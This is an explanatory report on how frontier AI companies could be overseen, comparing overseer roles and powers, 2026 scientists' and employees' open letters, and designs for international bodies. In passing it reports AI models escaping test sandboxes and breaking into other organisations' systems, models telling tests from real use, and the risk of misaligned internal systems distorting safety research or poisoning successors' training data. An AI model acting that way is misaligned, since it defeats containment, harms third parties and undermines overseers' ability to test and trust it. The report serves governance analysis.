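# Public oversight of frontier AI: what academic scientists demand, who could do it and with what powers

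## What it means to oversee an AI company

Overseeing frontier AI means that people outside the companies building the most capable AI systems examine and control those companies. An overseer can be a government agency, a private testing organisation or an international body, and its powers can range from giving an opinion to ordering a company to switch a system off. In September and October 2026, several groups of university scientists called for more oversight. Proposals for oversight differ considerably in what they would let the overseer see and do.

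### Frontier AI and its makers

An AI model is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data, in a process called training. A general-purpose model can then do many tasks, from summarising a document to writing computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which governments initiated at a summit and more than 100 independent experts wrote, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them.

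Which models count as frontier AI changes as the technology improves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Legislators usually want something easier to measure. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of laws and proposals, US bills tend to use the computing power that went into training, along with cost or revenue. A computing threshold is simple to apply but can miss a smaller model that is just as dangerous. With a capability test, it is unclear whether a company is covered until someone has tested its model.

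Few firms can afford to build leading general-purpose models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Why outsiders see little

An AI company's staff often use a model before the company releases it to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites statements from two companies. Anthropic said its Mythos model was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI said its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases.

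The internal version of a model can differ greatly from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because the company has left out the usual training to refuse harmful ones. An internal model may also have permission to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Much of the work internal models do goes into building the next model, so faults can carry over. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised system could distort safety research or poison its successor's training data.

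Outsiders can learn about a released AI system from user complaints, academic tests and press reports. They have almost no such evidence about systems a company uses only internally, so regulators depend on the company to tell them which systems exist and what those systems can do.

Some companies have voluntarily let outsiders examine their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, access to their most capable internal models. The companies could redact non-public information but had no right to approve the final publication. Any of them could have left partway through without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

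The same limit applied to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred, but readers could not check its reasoning. Even so, METR's access meant that the public did not have to rely only on Anthropic's account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

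Some secrecy is legitimate, because details of safeguards can help people get round them and details of research can help competitors. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive material to regulators and trusted third parties. In a September letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories object that voluntary openness goes only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026).

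### Advising, checking and deciding

An advisory overseer gives assessments or recommendations that the decision-maker can ignore. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts about new medicines but can go against their vote, as it did in 2021 when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

A body with a checking role has the right to examine the work of a company or regulator and publish its findings, but it cannot decide what happens next. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air accidents and can recommend a change to an aircraft but cannot order one. METR's work at the AI companies resembles checking, but it depends on the companies' consent, which they can withdraw.

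A body with a deciding role has legal authority to allow, restrict, stop or punish. In American aviation, that body is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and airlines.

Researchers disagree about whether one body should hold several roles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers borrow from nuclear regulation, finds that several authors favour a single external overseer with a clear mandate for auditing or incident response. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. Without that separation, it argues, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. A regulator also has a conflict of interest when it investigates the failure of a product it approved.

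### The six powers

An overseer's legal powers determine what it can do in any of these roles. Reporting power is the authority to require companies to disclose incidents, tests and plans. Civil aviation relies on this power. Airlines must report safety occurrences, and organisations and authorities share the information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents this arrangement as a partial model for AI. Few governments have an equivalent for AI. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

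Access power is the authority to inspect models, records, premises and staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper point out. These inspectors can discover things the operator has failed to report or has not noticed.

Standard-setting power is the authority to write the rules or technical practices that companies must follow. The US government tightened its aviation standards considerably after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Industry sometimes supports such rules. Aviation leaders championed the 1926 law that began federal certification because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without it.

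Approval power is the authority to require a company to get permission before it trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. The United States began requiring approval before medicines could be sold only after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937. Under that requirement, a company has to make its case before it can sell a medicine.

Stop power is the authority to halt a model's training or use, or to order its withdrawal. The FAA used the equivalent power over aircraft in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. It had certified the plane two years earlier, so it still needed the power to ground aircraft after approving them.

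Sanction power is the authority to fine or otherwise punish a company that breaks the rules. In 2005 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a fine of $5.45 million against the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had corroded a deep cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel.

These powers depend on one another. An agency that can approve models but cannot inspect them has to rely on the company's own evidence, and a reporting duty without a penalty is easy to neglect. AI is also harder to test against a standard than the products of the older industries. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that AI capabilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what to measure than they do about a clinical outcome or an airworthiness standard.

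### When a power can apply

A model passes through several stages, and an overseer can step in at any of them if it has the right power.

| Point in the model's life | What the company is doing | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planning the run and securing computing power | Require notice of a large run (reporting); refuse permission (approval) |
| During training | Running the computation and testing early versions | Examine the test results (access); halt the run (stop) |
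| Internal use | Letting staff and other AI systems work with the model | Require regular summaries (reporting); send inspectors (access); restrict certain uses (standard-setting) |
| Release | Offering the model to customers or the public | Prescribe tests (standard-setting); grant or withhold permission (approval) |
| After an incident | Finding the cause and limiting the damage | Demand an account (reporting); inspect the logs (access); order withdrawal (stop); impose a fine (sanction) |

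Rules for ordinary products mostly take effect at release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this is too late for AI, because some of the risk arises during development and internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites precedents for earlier oversight in other industries. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the FAA before it flight-tests a new aircraft, and a permit from the NRC before it builds a test reactor. The paper gives more weight to the precedents for toxins, pesticides and new chemicals, because their harms spread further and are harder to undo, and it expects the same of harms from AI.

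In March 2025, METR suggested that the US government prepare to require companies, if circumstances warrant it, to report training runs above a certain scale and submit their safety plans to outside review. Such requirements are harder to apply to models that companies use internally. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep adjusting an internal model and connecting it to other systems, with no release date to mark a new version. A single approval would soon be out of date, which is a reason to prefer regular reports or a standing right of access.

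Release is the easiest moment to identify, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Medicines regulators face a milder form of this problem, and they keep monitoring a drug after approval for long-term effects that the trials missed. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) recommends this practice for AI.

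The options for withdrawing a model after an incident depend largely on how the company distributed it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone may have a copy, and an order to withdraw the model will not recover those copies.

### Public, independent and scientific

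A public body answers to the public, usually through elected officials and the courts. An independent body is free of the company it examines, and a scientific one has researchers on its staff. Many proposals ask for all three qualities, but a body often has some of them without the others.

Independence is the most precisely defined requirement for oversight. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside organisations that work inside AI companies, says that a frontier AI company should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also requires evaluators to keep full editorial control.

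METR is scientific and largely independent, but it is a private organisation that no voter or legislature can dismiss. The companies have given it access to their models at no charge, and its account of the early 2026 exercise suggests that an evaluator can keep editorial control while depending on a company's goodwill. A company's own safety team may employ excellent scientists and still be neither public nor independent.

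Government bodies can lack scientific input even when they have the expertise in-house. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing institute, is part of the Commerce Department, which formally decided in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that CAISI was only marginally involved and that the outcome came from a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Public bodies can also lose their independence through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

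### Oversight in December 2026

No single body oversees frontier AI. Oversight still rests on the companies' own policies. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and most of what those frameworks contain is voluntary. Government institutes test some models before release, and CAISI has agreements to do so with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The EU and some US states, including California and New York, have made some of these practices law. The US federal government has acted faster than it has legislated. In June it barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, and it later delayed an OpenAI model before approving it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. It also reports that a White House group, the SI Force, has given frontier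 developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that three bills in Congress would create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models.

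## What academic scientists have asked for

University scientists who made public statements in September and October 2026 asked for much less than the three bills before Congress, which would let a regulator block a dangerous model. Only one of the scientists' three main statements proposes an overseer, which would collect reports and write standards. Some of the same scientists had asked governments for much stronger oversight in 2024.

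### The October letter on containment

On 13 October 2026, 420 scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. They were responding to incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. David Lie, a signatory from the University of Toronto, said the group wrote the letter after talking with people in both AI research and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

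People in those two fields can explain the same incident differently. Alignment researchers, who study how to make a model behave as its developers intend, can point to a model that pursued its task in a way nobody wanted. Security specialists are more likely to blame the sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain the model, and the people who set it up badly. The signatories accept both explanations and ask for more research on both problems. They warn that without immediate changes in practice, later incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

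Their first recommendation is that organisations working with "cyber-capable" models, meaning models able to carry out cyberattacks, should adopt high-assurance containment immediately. They should start by airgapping the models, which means disconnecting them from the internet. The recommendation covers anyone who develops, deploys or tests such a model, including outside testers and business users as well as the frontier companies. Following it would be expensive, because a disconnected model cannot search the web or work in a customer's online accounts.

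The second recommendation addresses that drawback. The scientists want an international body, set up in consultation with governments and a wide range of experts, to standardise best practices for alignment and for kinds of containment that allow a model some outside access. How much access is safe depends on how well developers can predict the model's behaviour, and the signatories consider that ability limited at present. The body would also record and track containment failures, incidents in which a model acts outside its closed environment.

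The third recommendation would require organisations to report security incidents involving a containment failure to the body, and the reports would eventually become public. The signatories want this for learning and accountability. The reports would also support the second recommendation, since a body deciding which connections are safe needs to know how containment has failed before.

The signatories come from 34 countries, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Nearly 70 of them, about one in six, are Canadian. The published list gives each person's institution and country but not their field, so it can't be broken down exactly by discipline. The machine-learning researchers include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Thomas Dietterich. The computer security researchers include the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh,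 Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University and Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The legal scholar Paul De Hert and the philosopher David Danks also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign.

Such a group has considerable authority on how to contain a model. Fewer of the signatories specialise in designing international institutions, and their letter has much less detail on that subject. They do not say who would fund or run the body, whether its members would be states, companies or scientists, or whether it could punish anyone. They write that organisations "must" report incidents, but they name no law or treaty that would require it. An international body normally cannot compel a private company to act unless a national government makes the body's decisions legally binding.

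The proposal also does not say that the body could inspect companies. Its register would therefore contain the failures that companies noticed and chose to report, plus any that a victim made public. The reporting duty apparently would not cover an attempted escape that the sandbox stopped, so the register would leave out near misses. The signatories do not define how capable a model must be to count as cyber-capable, or how long a report can stay confidential before it "eventually" becomes public.

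Of the six powers, the scientists asked for reporting power and a weak form of standard-setting power. It is weak because they want the body to standardise best practices but do not say that companies would have to follow them. They did not ask for access, approval, stop or sanction power.

Press accounts made the body sound stronger than the letter did. In the Reuters headline, the researchers wanted it to "enforce" safety standards. Reuters also reported that they wanted independent oversight of advanced models and considered voluntary commitments insufficient. Neither point is in the letter, though signatories may have made them to reporters. Riehl wrote that the scientists were pushing for an international AI regulator, and suggested that a solution might already be under way. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had floated a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing,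 evaluation and release of models. Unlike the scientists' body, such a board would have a say in which models reach the public. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026), from the Canadian Press, kept closer to the letter and described a call for better containment measures.

The 420 signatories therefore do not necessarily support a regulator, and a scientist could sign the letter while opposing any new power to block a model. Even so, the letter goes further than the White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a month earlier. That accord covers voluntary safety measures and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Incident reports would add to it if governments made them compulsory.

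### The Royal Society letter

Four weeks before the containment letter, 42 mathematicians, all fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* (2026), dated 16 September, expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and about what it meant for humanity and civilisation.

The mathematicians wrote that within three months, the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions in mathematics (Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). They argued that if AI can advance this quickly in their field, people should take seriously the warnings about cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. They added that by the time the danger is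 obvious to everyone, it may be too late to respond (Kovalenko, 2026, *Mathematicians speak of an extraordinary threat from AI*, a Ukrainian summary of the letter and its coverage).

The mathematicians asked the Royal Society to declare the situation an emergency and to use its standing to convey this to the government and the media. According to Kovalenko, they did not propose a plan for regulating AI or a moratorium on developing large language models. Their request would give the society an advisory role and would not place new obligations on AI companies.

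The signatories stated that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. This condition excluded the mathematician Terence Tao, who belongs to the Royal Society and supported the letter but has collaborated with the AI industry. Tao published a guest post by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green that explains why independence mattered. Green (2026) observed in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype or as an attempt to protect company interests. He argued that mathematicians could see for themselves that the speed of development was worrying.

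That argument is persuasive about speed, because mathematicians can read a proof and judge how hard the problem was without a company's help. They have no comparable first-hand evidence that a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The letter had less independent support on those dangers, where it followed warnings from AI executives of a 10 per cent chance that the technology would lead to human extinction within a decade. The exclusion rule made the group harder to dismiss, but it also removed people who had worked with the companies and knew more about their systems.

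Almost 200 researchers signed the letter within a day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). Mathematicians outside the society could sign a second version, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Luckhurst reported that another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by mid-November.

The society's most visible response was a conference, Mathematics in the Age of AI, at its London headquarters on 29 October. About 300 people attended in person and another 700 online. Green and Jon Keating, both of Oxford, convened it to look for a "constructive path" forward. Some of the programme was technical, including recent developments in number theory. Luckhurst doubted that the signatories had had a conference in mind.

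After the UK government's AI Safety Summit, the Royal Society had joined three other British academies in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The academies wanted systems to mitigate both the immediate effects of AI on people's lives and longer-term concerns about existential risk. The 42 mathematicians were asking for a far more urgent message on a subject the society already recognised as serious.

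### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration about AI companies. One of them posted the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize.

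The medallists used "misalignment" to describe a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. In AI research, the word usually means that a model behaves differently from what its developers intended. AI companies solve famous problems to show what their models can do, whereas mathematicians, in the medallists' view, solve problems mainly to gain understanding. After a difficult proof appears, mathematicians normally spend years presenting, discussing and simplifying it, until a student can learn the idea from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce results too quickly for this process to keep up. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to cite earlier work properly.

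In their declaration, the medallists write that AI's effect on mathematics will depend largely on the people who control it, and they call on mathematicians, AI companies and society to address the issues urgently. They do not ask for oversight, and they name no body that should examine the companies and no power that anyone should have over them. Nor do they ask the companies to do anything specific.

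That openness may have helped the declaration attract support. By 16 September its website listed more than 7,200 signatories. Tao's signature was notable because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video months earlier. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had since come to believe companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society.

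Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, refused to sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but described it differently. He disagreed chiefly with the claim that solving problems is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding. Some mathematicians work that way, he wrote, but others want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they had the wrong temperament. He also worried that the community might split into hostile camps.

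Gowers disclosed that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, has tried some of its models shortly before release and has free access to its most advanced subscription, but that the company has never paid him. Under the Royal Society letter's rule, someone would have had to decide whether this was "significant involvement", but the medallists set no such condition.

Other critics thought the declaration incomplete or mistaken. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains one reply from a university researcher and one from a company researcher. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, was not surprised that large corporations have commercial aims. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to reform universities and journals, which have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce. Timothy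 Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, expected the objections to become less convincing over time. He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that machine-generated proofs extend that practice.

Mathematicians had made more specific requests in June in the Leiden Declaration, with recommendations for individual mathematicians, mathematical societies, policymakers and industry. It had more than 2,100 signatures when Columbia News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. The Next Web reported that the drafters want societies to negotiate licences that stop companies from training models on published work without consent, and to insist on peer review for AI-assisted results. Their advice to policymakers begins with "Don't believe the hype". These measures would protect the integrity of mathematics, and most depend on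 mathematicians' own institutions. They would not give anyone the right to examine how a company trains or contains its models.

In September, nine mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration. The group has advised OpenAI on how to coordinate the release of mathematical results from an internal model.

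### Earlier open letters

Scientists have been signing open letters about advanced AI since 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Two months later, a one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The education company DeepLearning.AI quoted it in *Existential Risk?* in order to question it. In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, including the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (University of Oxford, 2024), made detailed recommendations in the journal *Science*. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable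 models and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared, and outside auditors to have access from the start of development. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice proposed international agreements on registering models and reporting incidents, and said developers should have to show that their most capable models were safe before deploying them. A September 2025 appeal for "red lines" urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit, with robust enforcement. The following month, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In March 2026, AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government joined The Elders' appeal, *Governments must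 act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026).

The October 2026 letter is therefore modest by the movement's standards. The *Science* paper called for governments to hold reporting, access, approval and stop powers, and the superintelligence statement would require someone to enforce a ban. Bengio and Hinton also signed the October letter, but that doesn't show they have given up their wider demands. The letter probably asks for less so that AI researchers and security specialists could agree on it, since they could support better containment without sharing a view on human extinction.

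### What the companies' own staff asked for

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the most ambitious proposal of the year. They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

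The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and institutional tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development across the whole frontier. They explained that companies could not slow down by themselves because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government is involved.

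The signatories asked for the means of slowing down to be developed, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. They named no overseer. Any workable way to pace the frontier would need more than an incident register. Someone would have to find out how fast each company was moving, then either persuade all of them to slow down together or compel them with the power to withhold approval or order a stop. By contrast, the academics' October letter names a body and asks for compulsory reports, but includes no means of slowing anyone down.

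The employees have better access to the evidence than the mathematicians, since they work with unreleased models every day. They also have a stake in the outcome, because a coordinated slowdown would keep their companies from falling behind rivals, and the people who run those companies would probably help design it. Outsiders therefore have reason to take the warning seriously but to want someone other than the companies to decide the terms.

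Academics and company staff overlap, however. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper and are listed among the July signatories as vice-presidents at Google and Meta. The outside evaluators who published their own letter on 18 September form a third group, since they want to work inside the companies while remaining independent of them.

The main statements compare as follows, with the most recent first.

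| Who signed | Which overseer | Which role | Which powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 scientists, October 2026 | A new international body | Closest to checking, but with no stated right to examine companies | Reporting; standard-setting, with no stated duty to comply |
| 42 mathematicians of the Royal Society, September 2026 | None; the Royal Society would warn government and media | Advisory | None |
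| 25 Fields medallists, September 2026 | None | None | None |
| 1,171 employees of AI companies, July 2026 | None named; the US government would support an international effort | Not specified | Not specified; compulsory pacing would need approval or stop power |
| Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | None named | Deciding, by implication | Prohibition until scientists and the public agree to lift it |
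| Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, May 2024 | National governments, with outside auditors | Deciding, with auditors in a checking role | Reporting, access, approval and stop |

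## The case for an international body

The containment letter proposed an international standards body and incident register, the only overseer that academics proposed in September and October 2026. Researchers had already spent several years designing international bodies for AI. Some of these bodies would do little more than collect reports, while others could order a country to stop training a model.

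### Why national rules may fall short

People can use an AI model over the internet from almost anywhere, so a model can harm a country whose government had no say in its development. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chemical or biological agent designed with AI in one country and released in another. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a country's own regulation may fail to protect it even within its own borders.

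Companies might also move to escape strict rules. In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024) warns of a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their rules to attract or keep the industry. For now this argument is weaker for frontier AI than for most software, because training a leading model takes a very large data centre. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures that Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A company could threaten to leave either country but would struggle to find enough computing power elsewhere.

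Rivalry between states is the more serious problem. If one country slows its companies down and another does not, the first falls behind and the second may still build the dangerous system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology lobbyists appear to have defeated a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. The Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals of its own amid worries about falling behind.

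Governments sometimes restrain their own companies without waiting for a rival government to do the same. The United States did so in June, when it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. But that decision limited who could use finished models, and it reduced the country's lead only slightly. Slowing training would reduce it more. Hashim and colleagues report that one bill now before Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. The bill is still a discussion draft.

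### A body that writes standards and keeps a register

The least powerful design for an international body is close to what the October signatories wanted. Ho and colleagues describe a fuller version, an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would write safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance later.

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis, shows how such a body can work. Its members are mainly finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. They agree on recommendations, which have no legal force, and review one another's progress in carrying them out.

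An AI equivalent could bring together technology ministries and government testing institutes. Companies would report incidents to their own governments, which would pass the reports on. A member that withheld reports would face criticism at most, and the others might never find out. The body would be useful mainly to countries that already wanted to learn from each other's failures. Its advantage is that governments could set it up without a treaty.

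### A body that certifies states

Trager and colleagues base their design on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines. Only its member countries can impose penalties. The US aviation authority, for example, stops airlines from opening new routes to the United States if their home country's supervision falls below the international standard.

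The proposed International AI Organization would likewise certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Any state could join. The board would include states with frontier companies, states without them, technical experts and civil society groups. National regulators would provide most of the information, although the organisation could monitor companies directly for countries that lacked the staff to do so.

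A country that refused to meet the standards would lose access to markets. Certified countries would ban imports of goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain, and they could stop exporting specialised chips to that country. Trager and colleagues suggest making it a condition of certification that countries impose these restrictions. Countries are usually tempted to leave the cost of punishing an offender to others, but under this rule a country that did so would risk losing its own certificate.

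The threat would work best against small countries. If Germany and Canada refused American AI, they would lose access to most leading models, and American companies design most of the chips the two countries might want to withhold. Customs officers would also find it hard to tell whether an uncertified model had helped write the software in a car. The design covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a project by putting the armed forces in charge of it.

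### A body that inspects

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declarations. If a country obstructs them, the agency can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea blocked inspections in 1993, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had warned other governments in time, but the warning did not stop the programme.

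An AI inspectorate would need the countries with the largest data centres as members. Each would declare what its computers were doing, and inspectors would visit the sites, examine records and interview staff. Refusing entry would itself count against a country. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate.

The nuclear model has a gap that would matter far more for AI. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA inspections only at sites they volunteer. If the leading AI powers had the same exemption, inspectors could visit only volunteered sites in the countries with about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

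### A body that enforces limits

The most powerful form of international body could set a limit on AI development and make countries keep to it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and, as support grew, gain binding authority to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 also wanted an international body in the long term, to make sure that states registered models, disclosed information about them and adopted "tripwires", warning signs that trigger action (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI could soon be beyond our control*).

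Every country able to train a frontier model would have to belong to the body. It would need continuous information from the data centres, because a company could break a limit on training between occasional inspections. It could respond to a refusal by imposing sanctions or cutting off the supply of chips. Hardware that reports how a chip is being used might also be able to switch the chip off. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such devices and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Otherwise, whoever controlled the switch would gain power over everyone else's AI.

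Governments have considered an international body this strong before. In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority to control dangerous nuclear activities worldwide, and its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have ended its bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. A cap on AI training would raise a similar difficulty. Freezing each country at its present level would preserve the American lead, but the United States would have little reason to sign a agreement that let China catch up.

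### The proposals on the table

Canada wants a "technology stability board". Mark Carney, the prime minister, said in September that a global body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Within days, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with G20 and G7 counterparts and said that the board would evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The Financial Stability Board does not examine banks' products before customers can buy them, so a board that decided on AI releases would need much more authority than the Financial Stability Board has.

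The global tech stability board does not yet exist. When reporters asked Solomon on 23 September, he would not say that Canada was leading the international effort. On 3 December he was still telling them that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

Carney had also joined the leaders and ministers of about 20 other countries and the European Commission in a joint statement that the Dutch government published on 22 September. They want companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They were more cautious about an international institution, asking UN members to "explore" creating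 one that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The signatories included Germany, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

The statement echoed an idea from Anthropic, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026). In June, Anthropic had said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible. The company had seen evidence that its models were becoming able to help train their successors. A week later, OpenAI published a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). They wrote that commercial and national competition was hard to escape, and that an international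 organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (OpenAI).

In the same post, Altman and Pachocki named building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, which The Decoder found awkward given the call for a brake. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI believes it can't slow down unless its competitors do too. But they also mean that OpenAI has not yet given up anything to support an international body. Neither company's call has led to a new organisation. The employees' letter in July went further, asking for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once (Fortune, 2026).

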